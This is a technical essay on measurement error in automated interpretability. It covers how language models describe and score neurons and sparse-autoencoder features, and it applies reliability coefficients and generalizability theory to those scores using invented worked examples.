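# Reliability and Measurement Error in Natural-Language Descriptions of Neural Activations

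## How neurons and features are described and scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe in words what the parts of another neural network respond to. Language models contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, too many for people to inspect individually. Researchers therefore give a second model some passages on which a neuron is active and have it write a short description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". To score the description, they have a model use it to predict where the neuron will be active in new text, and more accurate predictions earn higher scores. Researchers use the descriptions to choose which neurons to study or manipulate, and they use average scores to compare ways of dividing a network into parts. In both cases, they assume that a description and its score would be much the same if someone repeated the work with other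 passages or another model.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers using the surrounding text. In a transformer, the standard design, every layer contains a feed-forward block, and a neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that this block computes. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) associate each neuron with one column of weights. The block multiplies the incoming numbers by those weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that token, and by their definition the neuron has fired if the result is positive. A passage of 64 tokens therefore yields 64 activations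 for each neuron.

Many neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on things with nothing obvious in common. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by coding each concept as a combination of several neurons, so any one neuron takes part in several concepts. A single phrase about a polysemantic neuron has to leave something out, and what it leaves out may depend on which passages its writer saw.

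A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network meant to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activations x at one point in the language model and computes a much longer list h, nearly all zeros, from which it rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025) writes the standard version as

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

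where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and training sets the weights W and offsets b. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the other term penalises activity in h, and λ fixes the exchange rate between them.

Each entry of h is a feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic's announcement of that paper reports more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. The training objective does not refer to meaning, so a feature can be polysemantic too. But a feature, like a neuron, has one activation per token, so both can be described and scored with the same procedure. "Unit" below means either a feature or a neuron.

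### From a corpus to a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the procedure in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 both wrote and scored the descriptions. The steps have changed little since. To illustrate them, suppose that one SAE feature, called the delay unit here, is strongly active on words saying that a train, bus or flight is running late, and faintly active on the words around them. The researcher doesn't know this at the start, and can only run text through the model and observe how active the unit is.

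The researcher first needs a corpus. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), Bills and colleagues used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens of web text from RedPajama-v2. The corpus determines which units researchers can describe. The delay unit, for example, would be active constantly in local news but perhaps never in source code. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and on average 15% of the features in a layer were never active in those 10 million tokens. With the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

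The researcher then runs the model over the corpus and records the unit's activation on every token. This step is mechanical, but errors can occur. In August 2023, OpenAI disclosed in release notes, reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different nonlinear function from the one they were built with. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the median discrepancy in an activation was 0.009, and one in a thousand discrepancies exceeded 0.17.

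The researcher picks a sample set from the stored activations, the passages that the describer will see. Researchers usually rank passages by their highest single activation and take those at the top. Lee and colleagues say that Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 the top five excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, instead say that the method took the top 20 of 50,000 passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied the method to SAE features, ranks 64-token fragments, keeps the top 20 and passes five of them to GPT-4, so the two accounts of the original may each describe part of a similar rule. Paulo and colleagues show 40 passages of 32 tokens and compare three ways of choosing them: from the top, at random from all activating passages, or in equal numbers from each tenth of the activation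 range.

Suppose the five passages that activate the delay unit most strongly all come from reports about rail disruption. Passages about late buses and flights also activate the unit, but less strongly, so the sample set includes none of them.

The describer then receives these passages in a prompt. The original format put each token on its own line beside its activation, which Lee and colleagues found long and unnatural to read, at 2,338 tokens per prompt on average. Their alternative used 886 tokens by printing ordinary text with brackets around the most active tokens. Paulo and colleagues also mark the active tokens in whole passages, then list their activation strengths afterwards. In every format, the describer has to find what the active tokens share. For the delay unit, it produces the description "words saying that a train is running late", which fits the five passages about trains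 but is narrower than what the unit actually responds to.

### Simulation

To score the description, a scorer applies it to held-out passages, meaning passages that the describer did not see. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer reads the description and a passage and predicts the unit's activation on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations p and the actual activations a:

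r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are the averages and the sums run over tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, 0 means no linear relation, and negative values mean that the predictions tend to run the wrong way. Here is one six-token passage for the delay unit, with predictions from the description above and from a worse one.

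| | The | 8:15 | train | was | delayed | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Predicted from "words saying that a train is running late" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted from "railway vocabulary" | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows average 2. For the first description, the products of the deviations sum to 56 and the squared deviations sum to 62 and 56, so r = 56/√(62 × 56) ≈ 0.95. For "railway vocabulary", the same calculation gives about −0.06. The correlation does not depend on scale, so halving every prediction would not change it. Here it also depends heavily on one token, "delayed", as is typical for units that are active rarely and strongly.

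Because units are active so rarely, a handful of passages drawn at random would probably not activate a given unit at all, and a correlation can't be computed without variation in the activations.Escaping this problem usually involves "top-and-random" scoring. In the SAE protocol of 2023, the scorer simulates the feature on five highly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. This keeps the computation manageable, but it tests the description on text in which the unit is far more active than normal. Bills and colleagues also reported random-only scores, which Atkinson and Feucht note were generally lower.

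Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues considered an ablation score a better standard than correlation. To compute it, the researcher overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model is running, then compares the resulting change in the model's output with the change from overwriting them with the neuron's average. This took too much computation for routine use, so correlation, which tracked the ablation score reasonably well, served as a substitute.

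GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, and Bills and colleagues published descriptions and scores for all 307,200. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, have a description scoring at least 0.8, and the vast majority of the descriptions score poorly. The average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. A low score could mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that the describer missed a simple pattern, or that the scorer misapplied a good description, and the score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI says a score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, but warns that a high-scoring description could still do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Later tests on new inputs supported this warning, and in 2026 researchers re-examined the same neurons.

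The meaning of "simulation" has also changed in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a token-level correlation, following Bills and colleagues, but its printed scoring prompt calls for one number per text. A correlation over texts is an easier test because the scorer doesn't have to locate the active token.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the scorer must process every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with the open-weight model Llama 70B costs about $3,600 using the cheapest form of simulation. That form requires token probabilities, which many commercial models withhold, and without them the cost rises to $18,700. They propose cheaper scores, arguing that a description should serve primarily as a yes-or-no classifier of passages. An SAE feature is zero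 on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is active at all.

In detection scoring, the scorer reads the description and a shuffled batch of whole passages, some activating and some not, and answers yes or no to whether each passage matches the description. Suppose a batch for the delay unit has ten passages. Five are activating, four about late trains and one about a late flight. With the description "words saying that a train is running late", the scorer accepts the four about trains and rejects the one about the flight. It also wrongly accepts two of the five non-activating passages, one about the late train home after a concert and one about a train driver who is behind with the rent. It gets seven of ten right, so its accuracy is 0.7. Its recall, the share of activating passages it accepted, is 4/5. Its precision, the share of its yes answers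 that were correct, is 4/6.

The same answers can give different scores under different scoring rules. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper by Paulo and colleagues, first described detection in a July 2024 post, using 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones per feature. With that mix, a scorer that says yes to every passage would reach an accuracy of 50/70, or 0.71, even if the description were worthless. The post therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage, which would give that scorer 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

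Studies also differ in the passages they use. van der Ben and colleagues test on the ten most activating passages and ten random others, while Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating passages spread evenly over the activation range and 100 non-activating ones. The description that mentions only trains would score better under the first design, because it leaves out the weakly activating passages about buses and flights.

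Fuzzing applies the yes-or-no question to individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens in double angle brackets and judges whether those tokens fit the description. In "The 8:15 train was delayed again", brackets around "delayed" are correct and brackets around "8:15" are wrong. EleutherAI's version takes seven activating passages from each tenth of the activation range and marks five correctly and two wrongly. In the wrongly marked passages, it brackets randomly chosen inactive tokens, as many as the average number of active ones. The score is again an accuracy, a balanced accuracy or an AUC. EleutherAI's staff examined individual features and reported that the scorer was very poor at recognising wrongly marked passages, perhaps because the task was too hard for it. Plain accuracy would largely hide that failure, because correctly marked passages outnumber wrongly marked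 ones five to two. van der Ben and colleagues describe fuzzing ambiguously, as masking tokens in their text but as marking them in their prompt.

Scoring that costs $3,600 or more by simulation costs roughly $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, but the three methods do not measure quite the same thing. Across 800 descriptions scored by all three, Paulo and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Noise in the scores may explain some of the disagreement, but individual cases show that the methods also test different things. One feature, described as active on web links containing query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation because the scorer can distinguish a marked link from other marked text but cannot predict which part of the link will be active. Another,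 described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because such verbs also occur in many sentences where the feature is inactive.

All these methods penalize broad descriptions too little. If the describer had written "words about lateness" for the delay unit, the scorer would have found every late train, bus and flight. It would have erred only on passages about late payments or late goals, which are rare among randomly drawn non-activating passages. EleutherAI acknowledges the problem and suggests taking counterexamples from passages that activate similar features.

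Paulo and colleagues add three more scores. Surprisal scoring measures how much more a description helps a language model predict activating passages than other passages. Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query and uses a numerical measure of similarity to check whether activating passages are closer to it than other passages are. Intervention scoring is the only one of the five that concerns a feature's effects. It changes the feature's activation while the model writes, then measures how much the altered text raises the scorer's estimate of the description's probability.

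### Purity

Simulation, detection and fuzzing treat the activations as the truth and the scorer's answers as the prediction. Purity turns this round. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, draw natural passages from the highest activations and from lower levels, and have a language model rate how clearly each one expresses the description: 0 for absent, 1 for partial, 2 for clear. They discard the 1s. The ratings then serve as labels, and the question is whether the unit's activation ranks the 2s above the 0s. Purity is the average precision of that ranking,

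AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ,

where pⱼ and rⱼ are the precision and recall that result from accepting every passage down to the j-th activation threshold.

Suppose that six passages, in descending order of the delay unit's activation, concern a late train, a late train, a late flight, a late rail-replacement bus, a late train and a recipe. Against the description that mentions only trains, the scorer rates them 2, 2, 0, 1, 2 and 0. The bus passage, rated 1, is excluded. Recall rises by a third at each passage rated 2, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/4, so purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 ≈ 0.92. With the description "words saying that transport is running late", the flight and bus passages would also be rated 2, and purity would rise to 1 even though the unit's activations were the same.

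Low purity is meant to expose polysemantic units, whose strongest activations include passages unrelated to the description. But a wrong description can still score well. Puri and colleagues show a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". Its purity is high, and the error appears only in their clarity score, which tests whether new passages that a model writes from the description activate the feature. Purity, as an average precision, also has no fixed chance level, since a random ranking scores about the share of passages rated 2. A purity of 0.6 is therefore closer to chance when more of the passages are rated 2.

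This name, like the others, is not settled. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) adopts the measure from Puri and colleagues but words it in the opposite direction, as how well the description separates activating passages from the rest. Van der Ben and colleagues state at one point that purity requires no language model, although a language model supplies the ratings. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* uses "average precision" for the description score in SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs, but its formula gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, which is detection accuracy.

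### Where noise can enter

Anyone who measured the delay unit afresh would face eight choices again, and each could alter the description, the score or both:

- **The trained unit.** Another training run of the SAE might produce a somewhat different delay unit, or none.
- **The corpus.** News, encyclopedia articles and computer code contain different passages for the unit to be active on.
- **The sample set.** Five other activating passages might include a flight.
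- **The describer.** Another model or person, or the same model on a second attempt, might summarise the same five passages differently.
- **The wording.** "Late trains" and "rail delays" mean nearly the same to a reader and may still draw different answers from a scorer.
- **The test passages.** The held-out text might contain many late flights, or no late payments.
- **The scorer.** A more capable model might not have fallen for the train driver's rent.
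- **The scoring rule.** Correlation, accuracy, AUC and average precision can rank the same descriptions in different orders.

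## Reliability coefficients and generalizability theory

A student's essay mark depends on the student, but also on the question and the marker. Psychologists and educational researchers developed statistics to separate these influences, and those statistics also suit descriptions of neurons and features. The neuron or feature corresponds to the student, the sample set to the question, and the describer to the marker.

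These statistics measure reliability, the degree to which a measurement repeats when arbitrary conditions of measuring change. Validity, the degree to which it captures what the researcher wants to measure, needs separate evidence. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, contrasts a thermometer that fluctuates at random, which can't be accurate in any useful sense, with one that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. Similarly, a pipeline that always showed the describer the same five rail reports would return "words saying that a train is running late" for the delay unit every time, with nearly the same score, but the description would leave out buses and flights.

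Validity also depends on the intended use. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (Talbot, 2017) takes its definition from the professional testing standards, which tie validity to how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed purpose. The description that mentions only trains might be good enough to find the delay unit's strongest activations, but not to predict everything that would change if someone switched the unit off.

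### Classical test theory

Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E. The true score is the average that a unit would get over endless repetitions of the procedure. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores, so the variances across units add up, and reliability is the true scores' share of the total:

reliability = σ²(T) / σ²(X) = σ²(T) / [σ²(T) + σ²(E)].

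If a researcher scores every unit twice with independent errors, the covariance between the two rounds is σ²(T). The correlation between the rounds therefore estimates the reliability.

Reliability depends on how much the units differ as well as on how noisy the pipeline is. With an error variance of 0.06, reliability is 0.40 if the true scores have a variance of 0.04, but only 0.14 if the researcher has already discarded the poor units, shrinking that variance to 0.01. This is why Talbot calls reliability a property of scores and not of the instrument. In an example from Brennan's (2003) *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, 40 people wore the same kind of blood-pressure monitor in a laboratory, at home and at work. A single systolic reading had a reliability-type coefficient of 0.84 in the laboratory and 0.38 at home. People differed from one another by similar amounts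 in both places, but the error variance was ten times larger at home.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability from repeated scores. It is the variance between units divided by the sum of the between-unit and within-unit variances. The ICC has several forms, which can give very different values for the same data. Here are invented scores for three units, each described by two describers from the same sample set.

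| | Describer A | Describer B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay unit | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Second unit | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Third unit | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The one-way form, ICC(1,1), ignores which describer produced which score and counts every difference within a unit as error. With k scores per unit it is

ICC(1,1) = (MS_b − MS_w) / [MS_b + (k − 1)·MS_w],

where MS_b is k times the variance of the units' averages and MS_w is the average variance within a unit. Here MS_b is 0.08 and MS_w is 0.02, which gives 0.60.

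The two-way forms account for which describer produced each description. The variance component is 0.04 for units and 0.02 for describers, and the residual variance is zero because describer B scores exactly 0.2 lower on every unit. ICC(2,1) includes the describer component as error, giving 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. ICC(3,1) excludes it, giving 1. ICC(3,1) is suitable for ranking units with a single describer, since both describers give the same ranking, but comparing a unit described by A with one described by B requires ICC(2,1).

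The one-way form suits sample sets, because the third set for the delay unit has nothing in common with the third set for a unit that responds to legal clauses. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore use ICC(1,1) for random draws of passages and ICC(2,1) for corpora, describers and paraphrases. They call ICC(2,1) a two-way mixed model, though the usual name is two-way random. They generally read values below 0.50 as poor, from 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and above that as good. Estimates can fall below zero when scores vary more within units than between them. A share of variance can't be negative, so researchers usually read a negative estimate as zero.

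### The limits of a single error term

Suppose a researcher describes and scores 200 units twice, using new sample sets and a different describer the second time, and finds a reliability of 0.40. Classical theory divides the score variance into true variance, say 0.04, and error variance, 0.06, but does not separate the error due to sample sets from the error due to describers. If the error came entirely from the sample sets, describing each unit from five sets and averaging the scores would cut the error variance to 0.012 and raise the reliability to 0.77, while adding four describers who worked from the original set would not improve it. The reverse would be true if the error came entirely from the describers.

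Talbot makes the same complaint about essay tests, where classical theory has no separate component for the raters. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, likewise rejects a single ICC because it can't show whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the benefit of extra measurements, has the same weakness. It gives the reliability of an average of k scores as kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], where ρ is the reliability of one score, and it assumes that all the error shrinks as scores are added. Brennan tests it on a Californian science assessment in which three raters marked five practical tasks per student. With five tasks and one rater, the coefficient was 0.70. The formula predicts 0.82 for twice as many observations, but adding a second rater raised the coefficient only to 0.72.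 Raters hardly differed, while students did well on some tasks and badly on others, and a second rater on the same five tasks could not average out that variation. Ten tasks with one rater each gave more dependable results than five tasks with three raters each, with ten observations instead of fifteen.

### Generalizability theory

Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of Generalizability*, reinterpreted reliability as how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, count this as the first article on the theory, which they say deals with "multifaceted errors". In interpretability research, "generalizability" can also refer to whether findings in one model carry over to other models, as in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025).

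In Brennan's account, the researcher first names the object of measurement, which here is the unit, and the facets, which are the conditions of measurement that could have been different. The universe of admissible observations consists of all the combinations of conditions that the researcher would accept. For the delay unit, this might be every description that any of several capable models could write from any ten passages that strongly activate it. The universe score replaces the true score of classical theory. It is the unit's average score over the universe to which the researcher wants to generalize.

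The choice of universe is partly a question of validity, and Brennan notes that generalizability theory blurs the line between reliability and validity. If the universe contains only passages from the top of the activation range, even a perfectly reliable score provides no information about weak activations. The usual way of choosing passages can also hide a facet, the sample set. A pipeline that takes the top five passages from a fixed corpus gets the same five every time, so repeating it doesn't reveal the variation that would come from using different passages from another corpus of the same kind. Van der Ben and colleagues avoid this by drawing ten passages at random from the 100 most activating.

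A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand in for others that could have replaced them, and fixed if the researcher cares only about the conditions used. A laboratory that will always use one describer, and makes no claims about other describers, can treat the describer as fixed. Any tendency of that describer to do better on certain units then counts as part of what the laboratory is measuring. This raises the coefficient by narrowing the claim to that one describer. In Brennan's invented example of a writing test with three essay questions and two raters, the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 when the questions are treated as fixed. At least one facet has to stay random, because otherwise there is no generalization to assess.

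Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. One facet is nested in another if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other. The same terms describe how a facet relates to the units. Describers can be crossed with units because the same model can describe all of them. Sample sets have to be nested in units because each unit has its own activating passages, and a describer couldn't use reports of late trains to describe a unit for legal clauses.

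A generalizability study (G-study) first collects scores under varied conditions and estimates a variance component for each source of variation. A decision study (D-study) then uses these components to project how reliable other designs would be. When raters were people, researchers mostly used D-studies to decide how many raters and occasions a project could afford. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that with language models every condition requires API calls, so researchers can trade all the facets against one another within a single compute budget. It recommends starting with a small pilot.

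### A design for units, sample sets and describers

Let f stand for the unit, s for the sample set and d for the describer. Each score is the sum of an overall average and five effects:

X = μ + ν(f) + ν(s:f) + ν(d) + ν(fd) + ν(res).

The colon in s:f means "nested in". Each sample set is used for only one unit, so the data can't separate a set that is generally easy from one that happens to suit its unit, and s:f contains both effects. The residual contains a describer's unusual reaction to a particular set, differences between attempts by the same describer, and scoring noise.

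The researcher estimates the variance components by computing a mean square for each source, which is its sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, and then solving for the variances. The table illustrates this calculation with invented data from a G-study of 100 units, with two sample sets per unit and two describers, for a total of 400 descriptions.

| Source | What a large component would mean | Mean square (MS) | Formula | Variance component |
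|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | Some units consistently get better-scoring descriptions | 0.26 | [MS(f) − MS(s:f) − MS(fd) + MS(res)] / (n_s·n_d) | 0.040 |
| s:f | The score depends on which of the unit's passages the describer saw | 0.08 | [MS(s:f) − MS(res)] / n_d | 0.030 |
| fd | Different describers do well on different units | 0.04 | [MS(fd) − MS(res)] / n_s | 0.010 |
| d | One describer scores higher across all units | 1.04 | [MS(d) − MS(fd)] / (n_f·n_s) | 0.005 |
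| res | Everything else | 0.02 | MS(res) | 0.020 |

The generalizability coefficient Eρ² is the counterpart of classical reliability. It concerns relative decisions, such as ranking units, and counts as error only what can change the units' order:

Eρ² = σ²(f) / [σ²(f) + σ²(s:f)/n_s + σ²(fd)/n_d + σ²(res)/(n_s·n_d)].

Here n_s and n_d are the numbers of sample sets and describers in the planned design, which can differ from those in the G-study. The dependability index Φ is for absolute decisions, such as keeping every unit that scores above 0.8. A describer whose descriptions score higher for every unit would change which units pass, so Φ adds σ²(d)/n_d to the denominator.

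| Sample sets per unit | Describers | Descriptions per unit | Eρ² | Φ | Spearman–Brown prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Five descriptions per unit give considerably higher reliability when they come from five sample sets than when they come from five describers. With one sample set, Eρ² cannot exceed 0.04/0.07, or 0.57, however many describers take part, and with one describer it cannot exceed 0.80, however many sample sets are used. The design that reaches 0.80 with the fewest descriptions uses eight sets and two describers, or 16 descriptions per unit, whereas the usual pipeline produces one.

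A coefficient on its own can be hard to interpret, and Brennan advises reporting error variances alongside it. In the design with one set and one describer, the relative error variance is 0.06, so the standard error of a unit's score is 0.24. The same increase in a coefficient also takes proportionally more measurements when the coefficient is already high. In a design with one facet, by Brennan's calculation, raising a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more measurements, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

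Brennan gives a version of Φ for decisions based on a cut-off λ. It adds (μ − λ)² to both the numerator and the denominator because scores far from the cut-off are easier to classify. If the average score μ is 0.65 and λ is 0.8, the value for one set and one describer is 0.49, which is higher than 0.38 but still low for a rule used to choose which units people will study.

### Selected units and averages

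Researchers often score many units and keep those with the highest scores. With an Eρ² of 0.40, those scores will mostly fall when someone repeats the work. Suppose the average is 0.65 and a unit scores 0.95. Two independent scores for the same units have a covariance of σ²(f), so the best straight-line prediction of the second score from the first has a slope of σ²(f)/σ²(X), which is Eρ²:

expected retest score = 0.65 + 0.40 × (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.77.

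Extreme scores tend to regress to the mean on retest. A score of 0.95 usually reflects both a unit that is easy to describe and a lucky sample set, and a new set is unlikely to be as lucky. Low scores tend to rise, so a unit discarded at 0.35 should score about 0.53 next time. If the retest keeps the same describer and changes only the sample set, the slope is 0.50 and the expected score for a unit that first scored 0.95 is 0.80. If the original 0.95 had been an average over five sets and two describers, the expected score in a repeat of that whole design would be 0.88.

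OpenAI's list of just over 1,000 GPT-2 XL neurons includes only those whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. Scoring the same descriptions on new passages should lower their average score, by an amount that depends on how reliable the scores are.

An average over many units varies less between draws than the score of a single unit. Suppose a researcher scores 250 units with one describer, then redraws all the sample sets and scores the units again. The error variance for a single unit is σ²(s:f) + σ²(res) = 0.05, a standard error of 0.22. For the average of all 250 it is 0.05/250, a standard error of 0.014. The average will therefore stay nearly constant while the ranking of the units changes a great deal. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent across units. If the average moves by much more than 0.014 between draws, something common to all the units must also have changed,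 perhaps the test passages or the way the scorer read the prompt.

A describer's general advantage is common to all units, so adding units can't remove it. With both units and describers treated as random, Brennan's formula for the variance of a group average gives (0.04 + 0.06)/250 + 0.005 = 0.0054, and the describer accounts for over 90% of this. An average that is stable across sample sets could therefore still shift by 0.07 or more when a different model writes the descriptions.

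When SAE architectures are compared by their average scores, the object of measurement is the architecture rather than the unit. Variance between architectures is the signal, and differences between units become part of the noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) draws the same distinction for benchmarks scored by language models, treating the system being tested as the object where earlier studies had used the test item. This change makes the coefficient much harder to estimate, because a study may include hundreds of units but only a handful of architectures or systems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five language models across four benchmarks and four kinds of surrounding software, and found a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

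Variance components are also averages over units, and the error may differ between units. A unit that is active only on the word "delayed" will produce similar sample sets every time, while a polysemantic neuron could produce a different mixture with each draw. If σ²(s:f) is 0.01 for three quarters of the units and 0.09 for the rest, the average is still 0.03 and the overall Eρ² is still 0.40. With the other components unchanged, however, Eρ² would be 0.50 for the consistent units and 0.25 for the others.

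Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, tested whether dependability differs between essays in automated scoring. He treated the scoring software's 24 configurations as a facet and divided the essays into three groups by how unpredictable their vocabulary was. Dependability fell from 0.88 to 0.87 to 0.84 as unpredictability rose. These differences are small, but they meant that the least predictable essays needed more scoring conditions to reach the same target dependability. Neural units could easily differ more than essays written for one examination.

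Precision can also vary with the score. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a benchmark can have high overall reliability and still fail to separate the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. Detection scoring against random passages could have the same problem, because many decent descriptions will score close to 1 and their order will depend largely on noise.

### Turning descriptions into numbers

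The methods described so far require one number per description. The obvious choice is the description's score, but different descriptions can get the same score. For example, if half of a unit's activating passages are about trains and half are about flights, "late trains" and "late flights" could get the same detection score even though they match none of the same passages. A G-study of these scores would show perfect agreement.

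A more direct method is to compare the wordings. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how similar the texts are. Lee and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to compare descriptions from new prompts with the original GPT-4 descriptions. They mostly compared neurons whose original descriptions scored highly, since the originals were not known to be correct.

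No fixed cosine value marks two descriptions as unrelated. Van der Ben and colleagues found average similarities from 0.82 to 0.95 between descriptions of the same feature under different conditions, and concluded that the descriptions remained similar even where the scores did not. They used the embedding model E5-small-v2. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *E5-small-v2*, its cosines typically lie between about 0.7 and 1.0, and only their relative order matters. A figure of 0.82 might therefore be little higher than the similarity between descriptions of two unrelated features, which Van der Ben and colleagues do not report.

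Brennan describes a correction for chance agreement, (A − A_c)/(A_m − A_c), where A is the average agreement between two measurements of the same object, A_c is the average between measurements of different objects and A_m is the maximum. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average similarity across random draws was 0.89. With a maximum of 1, the corrected figure would be 0.09/0.20, or 0.45, if descriptions of different features had an average similarity of 0.80, and 0.21 if they averaged 0.86. Both baselines are hypothetical, but they show that 0.89 is hard to interpret without one.

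A language model can also judge how similar two descriptions are. *Position* (2025) argues that SAE research should prioritize features that reappear across training runs. It matched features from two SAEs and grouped the pairs by how similar their vectors were. GPT-4.1 then rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with dissimilar vectors, which served as a contrast group, typically got low ratings.

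The remaining method compares what the descriptions predict. A scorer applies both descriptions to the same passages, and the researcher measures how well the predictions agree. In the earlier passage about the 8:15 train, the predictions from "words saying that a train is running late" and from "railway vocabulary" have a correlation of 0.24, although both descriptions are about trains. This method probably comes closest to measuring what users of descriptions need, because two wordings that lead to the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. But it takes more work and adds the scorer's own errors to the comparison.

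The choice of agreement measure also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends Pearson correlation over cosine similarity for comparing activation patterns, because cosine similarity changes with the average activation level. In an image model whose neurons represent known concepts, adding 1 to every activation reduced cosine similarity's success at identifying those concepts from around 0.9 or higher to below 0.05. The other measures were unaffected.

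Yes-or-no predictions also need a correction for chance. If the predictions from two descriptions are each "yes" for 2% of randomly chosen passages, but never for the same passage, they match on 96% of passages because nearly all the predictions are "no". Cohen's kappa, which applies the chance correction above to matching answers, is about −0.02.

### The missing G-study

No published G-study appears to cross describers with units and give each unit several sample sets. Van der Ben and colleagues come closest. They vary the corpus, the draw of passages, the describer and the wording, and they estimate variance components, but they vary one factor at a time on partly overlapping groups of features. Their published model adds up separate effects for feature, corpus, draw, describer and architecture, so it has no term for a sample set that changes one unit's score in particular, or for a describer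 that does better on some units than on others. The percentages they report for corpus, draw, describer, paraphrase and architecture add up to about 100, which leaves no share for differences between features, and Eρ² cannot be calculated without that share.

Their ICCs don't have this problem, but when an experiment varies only one factor, its ICC counts whatever stays fixed as signal. In the invented example, redrawing the sample sets while keeping one describer would give an ICC of (0.040 + 0.010)/0.100, or 0.50. Changing the describer while keeping each unit's sample set would give an ICC(2,1) of (0.040 + 0.030)/0.105, or 0.67. Both would count as moderate. Someone repeating the work from scratch would change both the sample set and the describer, and the corresponding figure is then 0.38.

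## Experiments that vary one step of the pipeline at a time

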